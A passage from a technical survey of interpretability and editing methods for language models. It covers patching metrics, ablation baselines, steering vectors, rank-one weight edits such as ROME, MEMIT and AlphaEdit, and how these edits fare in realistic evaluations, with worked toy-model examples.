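$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

$R$ is 0 if the patch left the metric unchanged and 1 if it moved the metric all the way to the donor's value. For the toy patch on A, $R=(4-6)/(2-6)=0.5$. $R$ can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the metric barely differs between the two unmodified runs.

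The probability of the correct answer is easier to explain, but it responds unevenly to changes in the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda looked at two heads known to lower the score of the correct name. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected only if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean, a threshold almost as large as that maximum drop, and one of the two heads did not meet it. When they replaced every name in the sentence, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detected, although the logit difference still detected both.

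Logit difference can make a patch that simply damages the model look like a partial success, because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer and the damage can lower that answer's score. Checking the scores of the right and wrong answers separately guards against this. Accuracy and rank change only when a threshold is crossed, so they are better suited to confirming a hypothesis than to finding one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, so it detects damage anywhere in that distribution but also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

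### Noise or another prompt

Adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words is an alternative to writing a corrupted prompt. Meng and colleagues (2022) used this method in an influential study that located factual recall in early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one of the same length. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out under token replacement. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

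On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with 500 prompts, the two kinds of corruption, token replacement and noise, detected different heads. With probability as the metric, token replacement found three of four "S-Inhibition" heads and one of three "name mover" heads, while noise found two S-Inhibition heads and no name movers. Noise also gave a negative score to a first-layer head that earlier work had found helpful.

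Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise both removes the information and disrupts the mechanism. Name mover heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, they gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the names' roles, while noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The S-Inhibition heads largely determine where the name movers attend. Restoring them recovered the full normalized logit difference after token replacement (1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). This supports Zhang and Nanda's explanation for one circuit in one small model. They do not claim that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

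Two other choices affected the results. Patching several neighbouring MLP layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their individual effects, so a high peak from a "window" of layers measures the effect of the whole window, not just the layer at its centre. When both names at the start of the sentence were changed instead of the repeated name later on, almost every method found all three name movers, most of which the other corruption had missed. An experiment can therefore miss an important head because the corrupted prompt leaves the relevant information unchanged.

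### Patching with prompts that disagree

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) took prompt design further in *Test, then Route*. They gave models a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a number. They wanted to find the layer at which the stream holds the result of the test (true or false) and the layer at which it holds the answer word. In ordinary prompts, each result always goes with the same word, so they also used donors with the rule swapped, where true leads to "cat" and false to "dog".

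In one example, the recipient has the ordinary rule and a true condition, so its answer is "dog". The donor has the swapped rule and a true condition, so its answer is "cat". At one layer, the patch replaces the recipient's stream at the last token with the donor's. If the donor's stream holds the truth value there, the recipient's answer remains "dog", because later layers still apply the recipient's own rule. If it holds the answer word, the answer becomes "cat".

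In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, this donor never changed the answer at layer 22 and changed it 99 per cent of the time at layer 23. A donor with the swapped rule and a false condition, whose own answer is "dog", changed the answer almost always in layers 20 to 22 and never at layer 23. Patching at the number's position had its largest effect in layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20, which suggests that the model evaluates the condition there and later moves the result to the last token. Of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, 17 met the criterion that Thavarasa and Sukumar had fixed in advance for an isolated truth value.

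They also guarded against patches that merely break the model. They counted a changed answer only if the two answer words together kept at least 30 per cent of the probability. A patch along a learned "truth" direction recovered 0.67 of the distance to the donor, while a patch along a random direction of equal length recovered 0.03.

Subspace patching did less well on the step from truth value to answer word. A subspace trained to swap "dog" and "cat" worked on every held-out example, but changed at most 1.3 per cent of answers when the words were "fox" and "owl". Without that transfer test, the subspace would have looked like a general mechanism for choosing the answer. The task is artificial and each combination was run only once, so the method may prove more useful than the findings about particular layers.

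### What to put in place of an ablated activation

Ablation needs no second prompt, but it needs a replacement value, and researchers disagree about which one is neutral. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later components treat the input as a different one or receive a combination that never occurred in training. A large drop in performance may come from either effect.

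Zero ablation assumes that a zero vector carries no information. That is doubtful, because later layers were trained with the component's usual output, which may be much the same vector on every input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) used ablation to reduce models to the parts needed for one task. It found zero ablation too aggressive, because more components had to be kept to preserve the reduced model's performance. It suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give relevant components in later layers a residual stream unlike any they normally receive.

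Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only the information that varies across the set. If all the prompts are English sentences about two people, neither method will reveal the components that handle English grammar. That suits a researcher studying how the model chooses between two names, but not one who wants to find everything the model needs. The average may also be a vector that no single input produces. Resampling avoids this by using a real output, but that output can conflict with the rest of the residual stream.

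Optimal ablation takes the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the unmodified prediction, $M(x;a)$ is the prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between them. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can give a smaller expected loss. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling only averages the losses of many constants, so it can't beat the best one.

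The toy model shows the differences when one ablates A on both prompts, whose unmodified outputs are 6 and 2.

| Replacement for A's output | What it assumes | Outputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | zero carries no information | 3 and 1 | 5 |
| Mean, (1, 1) | the average is neutral, and what is constant does not matter | 5 and 3 | 1 |
| Resampled, (1, 2) or (1, 0) | any usual value is neutral if it is unrelated to the input | 6 or 4, and 4 or 2 | 2 |
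| Optimal, for example (1, 1) | the smallest possible loss is the right measure | 5 and 3 | 1 |

The mean happens to be optimal here because the ReLU stays on and the error is squared. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, however, the median component's loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of its loss from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of its loss from resampling and 33.0 per cent of its loss from mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, any loss above the optimal is spoofing, so most of the loss the usual methods measure for a typical component would not come from deleting information.

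That conclusion depends on accepting their question of how well the model could do without information from the component. A researcher who wants to know what happens if a component outputs nothing has a reason to use zero. The optimal constant also has to be found again for each task. However, ablation with the optimal constant gave the component ranking closest to that from ablation with a matched prompt in which the names are replaced, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

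Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because a matched donor changes one thing and keeps the model closer to its normal activations. Ablation is still common in large comparisons because it is hard to write suitable donors for every task. It can understate a component's importance if other components compensate for the loss, and it can make a component seem more specific to a task than it is.

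Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with fast approximations to patching, then compared the damage from setting each circuit's activations to zero with the damage from doing the same to a random set of the same size and composition. For most tasks, removing the circuit hurt more, which is the usual evidence that a circuit matters. They then removed circuits belonging to other tasks. With one of their two extraction methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with the other method by 5.4 points more. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, but the neurons varied from one example to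 the next. The conclusions also held under mean ablation, so they do not depend on setting activations to zero. The effect of ablating a circuit therefore needs to be compared with the effects of ablating a random set of equal size and ablating a different task's circuit.

### Where steering vectors come from

Activation Addition, the method of Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, builds a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For "Love" and "Hate", it pads the prompts to the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the stream on entering a chosen layer $l$. It then adds the difference, multiplied by a coefficient $c$, to the stream of the user's prompt:

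$$h^{l} \;\to\; h^{l} + c\,\big(h^{l}_{+} - h^{l}_{-}\big).$$

The difference has one vector for each token position in the padded pair, and the method aligns these vectors with a chosen position in the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues compare the added vectors, which are constant and untrained, to the model's bias terms.

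One pair of prompts is quick to try but carries much that has nothing to do with the intended concept, such as the length and spelling of the two words. Averaging over many examples reduces this. A difference of means is

$$s = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} h_j^{-},$$

with activations taken at a fixed layer and token position. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) calls it a common approach to finding a direction. In Contrastive Activation Addition the examples are paired prompts with contrasting answers. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the groups, the positions and the rule for normalizing all affect the resulting direction, so two "honesty vectors" for the same model can differ a good deal. Anything else that separates the groups on average, such as a more formal tone, ends up in the vector as well.

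The third option is to keep the weights fixed and train the vector by gradient descent until the model produces the desired output. This optimises the effect directly, but the vector may have little to do with what the model computes on its own. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for the same task several times and got different directions on each run, although the sites with large changes in length were more stable.

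### Layer, strength and positions

Turner and colleagues say that the middle layers work best, in line with earlier work. But when they tested a vector for the topic of weddings in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it was most effective at layer 6. Over 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings when the vector was added there, compared with about 2 per cent normally. The vector already worked at the first layer, and its effect weakened after layer 6. The best layer may also depend on the input. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small model in which one layer is best for some inputs and another layer for the rest, and steering at the wrong layer can push the behaviour the wrong way. This constructed example does not show how often the problem occurs.

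Normalization explains why more strength stops helping. Layer normalization ignores the overall length of a vector, so

$$\mathrm{LN}(h + c\,v) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h/c + v\big) \to \mathrm{LN}(v)\quad\text{as } c\to\infty .$$

With a large enough $c$, later components at that position read almost nothing but the steering vector, regardless of the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses difference-of-means vectors in a simplified model and checks the predictions on several real models. It describes the same end state, in which probability concentrates on a few tokens or the output no longer depends on the prompt. It proposes finding the largest strength before this happens, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

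In practice, people choose the layer and strength by trial and error. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested its models at layers 16 and 20 with whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, using five test questions for each combination. It selected the setting that produced the strongest trait among those with an average coherence score of at least 75, then tried strengths up to 0.5 above and below it in steps of 0.1. With five questions per setting in the coarse search, chance can easily determine which setting is selected.

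Coefficients such as 2 or 5 mean little without the lengths of the vectors. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and stormy seas, reports $\|c\,v\|/\|h\|$, the length of the added vector relative to the stream at that layer, and tests eight values from 0.05 to 0.5. Steering middle layers at the higher strengths gave the most control but the least coherent text, and moving from calm to storm was easier than moving back. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested whether activations alone can predict how well steering works, using the distance between the positive and negative examples, and found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours.

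Methods also differ in the positions they change. Activation Addition changes only as many positions as its prompt pair has tokens. Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues developed independently in 2023, adds the same vector to selected attention heads at every position. *One Token Can Be Enough* likens steering at the last input token to adding words to the prompt, since both affect later tokens through attention. Steering that continues during generation also changes each new token's activations directly, so its influence does not depend on the model attending back to the altered prompt. The same coefficient is therefore a much larger intervention when a hook applies it to 200 generated tokens rather than one.

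### Scaling an activation

Instead of adding a new vector, one can make an existing activation longer or shorter. Stoehr and colleagues compare the two:

$$h \to h + \beta v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \to h\,(1+\beta\alpha).$$

$\beta$ sets the overall strength, and training finds the vector $v$ or the single number $\alpha$ for each site. Scaling also adds a vector, $\beta\alpha h$, but this vector is always a multiple of the activation $h$. Scaling is zero ablation when the factor $1+\beta\alpha$ is 0, and it reverses the activation when the factor is negative. In the toy model, doubling A's output on the first prompt adds another $(1,2)$ and gives 9, but scaling cannot make A write in a direction in which it wrote nothing.

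This restriction makes the intervention small. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one site per layer, scaling requires 912 numbers and steering vectors require 1,459,200. Stoehr and colleagues compared the two methods on two simple tasks, IOI and questions whose prompt contradicts a known capital city. Scaling switched the model between the right and wrong answers about as well as trained vectors did, with a similar effect on unrelated tokens and changes at fewer sites. The vectors did better on the training prompts but lost more of their effect on new ones. Because each number belongs to a fixed token position, the basic method works only for prompts of one length. A second version computes the factor from the activation and also works when the length varies.

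## The case for editing the weights

Steering stops when the hook is removed, so researchers who edit weights argue that a lasting change should be made in the weights, where the model stores what it has learned. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, for example, persists from one run to the next only in the weights. If a stored fact is wrong or outdated, correcting the weights fixes it for everyone who loads the edited file, in any software that runs the model, with no special code.

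The effect of a weight edit can also depend on the input without any extra mechanism. The simplest weight edit has rank one, $\Delta W = u\,k^\top$, and adds $u\,(k\cdot x)$ to the output for an input $x$. This term is large for inputs that point along $k$ and zero for inputs at right angles to it. Such an edit can change the answer about one landmark and barely affect answers about other landmarks, if their inputs are different enough.

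In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). If middle-layer MLPs recall facts, as their patching experiments had suggested, rewriting one MLP matrix should change a fact. The edit should also affect more than one sentence, because knowledge of a fact generalizes across contexts, unlike words repeated by rote, as Meng and colleagues put it on their project page. The algebra below works for any matrix, whether or not patching experiments show where to edit.

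### Deriving the rank-one edit

In an MLP, the vector of hidden unit values can be treated as a key, $k$, and its product with the output matrix $W$ as a value, $v$. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) The matrix then stores many key-value pairs, with $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for each. In ROME's interpretation, the key at the last token of a name identifies the subject, and the value contains what the model recalls about it.

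Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use. The edit should make a chosen key $k_*$ return a new value $v_*$ and disturb the results for the old keys as little as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \|\Delta W\,K\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (W+\Delta W)\,k_* = v_* .$$

The norm sums the squared changes over all old keys. Meng and colleagues instead minimize the error $\|(W+\Delta W)K-V\|^2$, where $V$ holds the old values, and assume that the trained $W$ already minimizes $\|WK-V\|^2$. Under that assumption, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so they give the same edit.

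Write $C = KK^\top$, assume that it has an inverse, and introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta W$ to zero gives

$$\Delta W\,C = \Lambda\,k_*^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top .$$

The best edit therefore has rank one without anyone having required it. Substituting it into the constraint gives $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_* = v_* - Wk_*$, and hence

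$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The column vector $v_*-Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the edit should produce and the one the matrix returns now. The row vector determines how much of that gap each input receives. For any other key $k$,

$$\Delta W\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*).$$

The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself. $C$ measures how large the old keys' components are along each direction, and its inverse weakens the edit along the directions where they are largest. The keys stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ by averaging $kk^\top$ over a sample of Wikipedia text. An average works as well as a sum because the scale of $C$ cancels in the formula.

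Finding the new pair takes two steps:

1. To get $k_*$, they run the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and record the hidden vector at its last token. They average this over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens, so that the key does not depend on one context.
2. To get $v_*$, they freeze the weights, replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" helps to preserve everything else about the subject.

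The search for $v_*$ is an activation intervention. ROME finds a vector that gives the desired output when a hook inserts it, then changes $W$ so that the model produces the vector without the hook.

### Side effects in the toy model

Suppose that on the first prompt, $(2,1)$, component A should write $(1,0)$, as it does on the second prompt, instead of $(1,2)$. Set $k_*=(2,1)$ and $v_*=(1,0)$, and let $C$ be the identity matrix. The gap is $(1,0)-(1,2)=(0,-2)$ and $k_*\cdot k_*=5$, so

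$$\Delta W=\frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.8&-0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output on the first prompt becomes 4, as it did when a hook replaced A's output with its value from the second prompt. Unlike the patch, the edit stays in place for other inputs.

| Input | A writes, before | A writes, after | Output, before | Output, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
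| (2, 1), first prompt | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| (1, −2) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 2 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1), second prompt | (1, 0) | (1, −0.4) | 2 | 1.6 |

Input $(1,-2)$ is at right angles to $k_*$, so its output doesn't change. Input $(1,0)$ has a dot product of 2 with $k_*$, compared with 5 for $k_*$ itself, so it receives two fifths of the change, and A's second coordinate falls by 0.8. Even the second prompt, which supplied the desired value, no longer gives its old output. No nonzero change to a matrix can avoid such side effects, because it affects every input except those at right angles to all the rows of the change. A real MLP has thousands of hidden units, which makes it easier for keys to be nearly orthogonal, but Meng and colleagues expect unwanted changes mostly in subjects related to the edited one.

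Changing $C$ shifts the damage from some inputs to others. If the old keys had larger second coordinates, so that $C=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, the lower row of $\Delta W$ would be about $(-0.94,-0.12)$. A's output on the second prompt would change by 0.12 instead of 0.4, but its output on $(1,0)$ would change by 0.94 instead of 0.8.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to measure such side effects. It contains 21,919 false statements, with paraphrases and questions about related subjects. They edited GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements, one at a time. ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For related subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer matched ROME on the edited statements, but reduced the figure for related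 subjects to 40.4 per cent.

In one example, an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not also place Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

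### From one fact to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches. Their method, MEMIT, drops the exact constraint and minimizes the total error over old and new pairs together. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$, the new values as columns of $V_1$, and $R=V_1-WK_1$, the solution is

$$\Delta W = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top].$$

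The number $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. In the toy model, with the same $k_*$ and $v_*$ and $C_0=5I$, the old keys make the edit half as large, so A writes $(1,1)$ on the first prompt.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector $\delta$ that produces the new answer when added to the residual stream after layer 8, at the subject's last token. MEMIT then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of $\delta$. Because this edit changes the inputs of later layers, MEMIT runs the model again, measures what is still missing, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of that. It repeats this process up to layer 8, which supplies all that remains. If every layer hit its target exactly, each would contribute a sixth of $\delta$, and no single matrix would need a large change.

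After a batch edit of 10,000 real facts, GPT-J correctly answered 96.7 per cent of questions about the edited facts and 89.7 per cent of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When ROME was used to edit the same facts one after another, accuracy was 21.0 per cent on the edited facts and 0.9 per cent on unrelated questions.

Facts change over time, though, so maintainers have to edit a model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated editing with either ROME or MEMIT damages earlier knowledge, slowly at first and then abruptly. ROME was more prone to collapse after a single bad edit, while MEMIT had a longer gradual phase.

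AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaces the compromise with a restriction. Let $K_0$ hold the keys of the knowledge to preserve. The method computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keeps those with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and forms the projection $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$. Since $PK_0=0$,

$$(W+\Delta W\,P)\,K_0 = W K_0 ,$$

whatever $\Delta W$ is. AlphaEdit then chooses $\Delta W$ to minimize

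$$\|(W+\Delta W P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta W P\|^2+\|\Delta W P K_p\|^2 .$$

The three terms fit the new facts, keep the change small, and avoid disturbing the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits.

Suppose the toy edit must leave the output for the second prompt, $(0,1)$, unchanged. Then $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, and without the penalty on size the lower row of the edit is $(-1,0)$. The first prompt still gives 4, and the second still gives exactly 2. The unprotected input $(1,0)$ is affected more than under ROME, because A now writes $(0,0)$ instead of $(0,0.2)$. Protecting $(1,0)$ as well would leave no direction in which to edit.

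Real models come close to that situation. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more keys than the space has dimensions, and eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. They therefore treat every eigenvalue up to $10^{-2}$ as zero, which makes the protection approximate even for the sampled facts. The method doesn't guarantee this protection for other facts unless their keys lie in the same directions.

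Fang and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. AlphaEdit made the new answer the more probable one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT, and scores on six general language tasks stayed roughly stable through 3,000 edits. But the model preferred the correct answer for related subjects less often, with the share falling from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent.

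### Task vectors and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning edits weights too, with training examples in place of a formula. The edit it makes is the difference between the weights after and before, which researchers call a task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\tau .$$

Here $\theta$ lists all the model's weights. A positive $\lambda$ adds what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a negative one is meant to remove it or push the model the opposite way. One can also add several task vectors computed from the same starting model, or take the difference between two task vectors from opposite kinds of training, as in contrastive weight steering. Some papers instead use "task vector" for a vector of activations.

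If fine-tuning had produced the toy edit above, adding half of it would make A write $(1,1)$ on the first prompt, for an output of 5. Subtracting all of it would make A write $(1,4)$, for an output of 8. A's output changes in proportion to $\lambda$ because the edit touches only one matrix. When two matrices in sequence change, their product is

$$(W_2+\lambda\Delta_2)(W_1+\lambda\Delta_1)=W_2W_1+\lambda(\Delta_2W_1+W_2\Delta_1)+\lambda^2\Delta_2\Delta_1 .$$

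The last term means that subtracting a task vector need not have the opposite effect of adding it, even before any nonlinearity is applied. The effect on behaviour therefore needs testing, even though the arithmetic on the weights is exact.

A low-rank adapter, as in the LoRA method mentioned earlier, restricts the change to each matrix from the start:

$$\Delta W = U V^\top=\sum_{j=1}^{r}u_j v_j^\top .$$

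This is a sum of $r$ rank-one edits of the same form as ROME's. Each $v_j$ determines which inputs trigger an edit, and the matching $u_j$ determines what the edit adds. Gradient descent on examples finds both. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Adding $UV^\top$ to $W$ after training lets the model run without any additional parts. An adapter has no equivalent of $C$. It doesn't change the matrix's output for an input at right angles to every $v_j$, but in ordinary training only the examples steer the $v_j$ away from inputs whose outputs should stay the same.

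*Transmuting prompts into weights* computes sums of rank-one edits by least squares instead. It measures how an instruction changes the attention outputs, then finds a matrix change that reproduces the effect when the instruction is absent. The edit made a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rewrite toxic comments without being told to. Toxicity fell from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, about the same as with the instruction in the prompt (6.7). The edited model also recalled an invented dictionary of 32 entries with 91 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably when the questions used a different template from the one used to compute the edit, which suggests that the edit had partly fitted that template's wording.

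### How edits hold up in realistic tests

Many evaluations of knowledge editing use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once over the whole text. The model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the correct earlier tokens, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In ordinary use, the user doesn't supply the correct answer, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the output.

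Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other shortcuts inflate the results. They assembled 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. They made the test stricter one step at a time on 3,000 of these questions, with a separate edit of Llama 3 8B for each question. The tests used a corrected version of ROME.

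| Test (each row adds one change) | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test: bare question, teacher forcing, answer cut to the right length, partial matches count | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges whether the answer is correct | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
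| The model itself ends the answer | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. That is a bad answer for a user, but it is a different failure from not having stored the fact.

Yang and colleagues report an even lower average success rate, 38.5 per cent for six methods on Llama 2 7B, where earlier work had reported about 96. That average includes two methods, GRACE and WISE, that put new facts in added modules and scored 1.2 and 21.6 per cent. The four that change existing weights averaged 52 per cent. That is still poor for methods meant to correct errors, but it is not a reason to leave the original weights alone.

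Repeated editing was far more damaging. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models tested answered more than 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. Fine-tuned models answered 40.5 per cent correctly on average, but lost much of their unrelated knowledge, scoring between 0.4 and 20.4 per cent on it. MEMIT did best when all 1,000 facts were edited in a single batch, though even then no method reached 30 per cent. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) reports that GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 also lost earlier edits made with ROME or MEMIT and kept only part of the latest ones.

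Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which addresses this problem. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced its main scores on the original three models, then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had found, but deteriorated after about 5,000. Long sequences of edits also lowered scores on reading and common-sense benchmarks and changed when the models refused requests. Results on newer models were uneven. In Llama 3.2 1B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 91.7 per cent of edits, but the rate at which the model preferred the correct answer for related subjects fell from 85.1 to 60.0 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the method relies on architectural details that some newer models lack.

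The approximate projection probably explains part of the decline. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a finite sample of keys gives only an approximate null space, so each edit leaks a little into the knowledge it should protect, and the leaks add up. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this leakage over 10,000 edits and proposes a correction and a stronger constraint that protects earlier edits. It reports that methods with this constraint remained effective in GPT-J and Llama 3 after all 10,000. *LyapLock* (2025) makes a similar claim for its own method and shows older editors producing meaningless characters or repeated words after the same number of edits. On longer passages of text, the method in *ManiEdit* (2026) lost between 1.0 and 2.3 points of ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference text, when the sequence grew from 500 to 1,000 edits, while a competing method lost more than 11.

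These newer results come from the methods' own developers and need the kind of independent check that AlphaEdit has had. That check was lenient on CounterFact, where Suresh and Hariharan counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This is much easier than producing the new answer and stopping. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) observes that even under stricter scoring, a judge who reads the full answer sees only text, and so cannot tell whether the new fact has replaced the old one in the model or only masks it for the wordings tested.

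## The case for explaining models by ablating parts of their weights

The editing methods described so far change a matrix without anyone knowing what the rest of it does, so some researchers want to explain the weights before editing them. They divide a model's weights into parts, remove most of the parts on each input, and treat the ones the model needs as the mechanisms it uses on that input.

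### Why look for mechanisms in the weights

Training changes only a network's parameters, so Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, think it natural to look for the network's mechanisms there. They regard activations as the results of those mechanisms. A mechanism may span many neurons and several layers, but a single list of weight values can still describe it. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue this way, removing those values should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

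Braun and colleagues mainly criticise sparse dictionary learning, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each direction as a feature. One problem is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary breaks features into narrower ones. Even if a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, a dictionary can keep adding specialised directions so that fewer are active at a time. Braun and colleagues argue that the number of weight parts can't keep growing in this way, because the parts must add up to the original matrix.

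The other problem is that a list of separate features doesn't explain the geometry of their directions, such as why the direction for Einstein in one dictionary lies close to those for physics, Germany and famous people. Braun and colleagues suggest that the Einstein direction has a physics part because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to it, but they did not test this explanation experimentally.

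*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) adds an objection to transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate how a layer transforms its input. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces and may use different nonlinear functions, so it can compute things that the layer cannot. Any combination of parts of the weights, by contrast, is a possible set of weights for the original network.

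### Dividing a matrix into removable parts

In its current form, parameter decomposition works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, $W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which standard factorizations such as singular value decomposition do not allow.
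2. For each input $x$, give every part an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each part by a mask $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays, while a part with importance 0 can stay, go or shrink.
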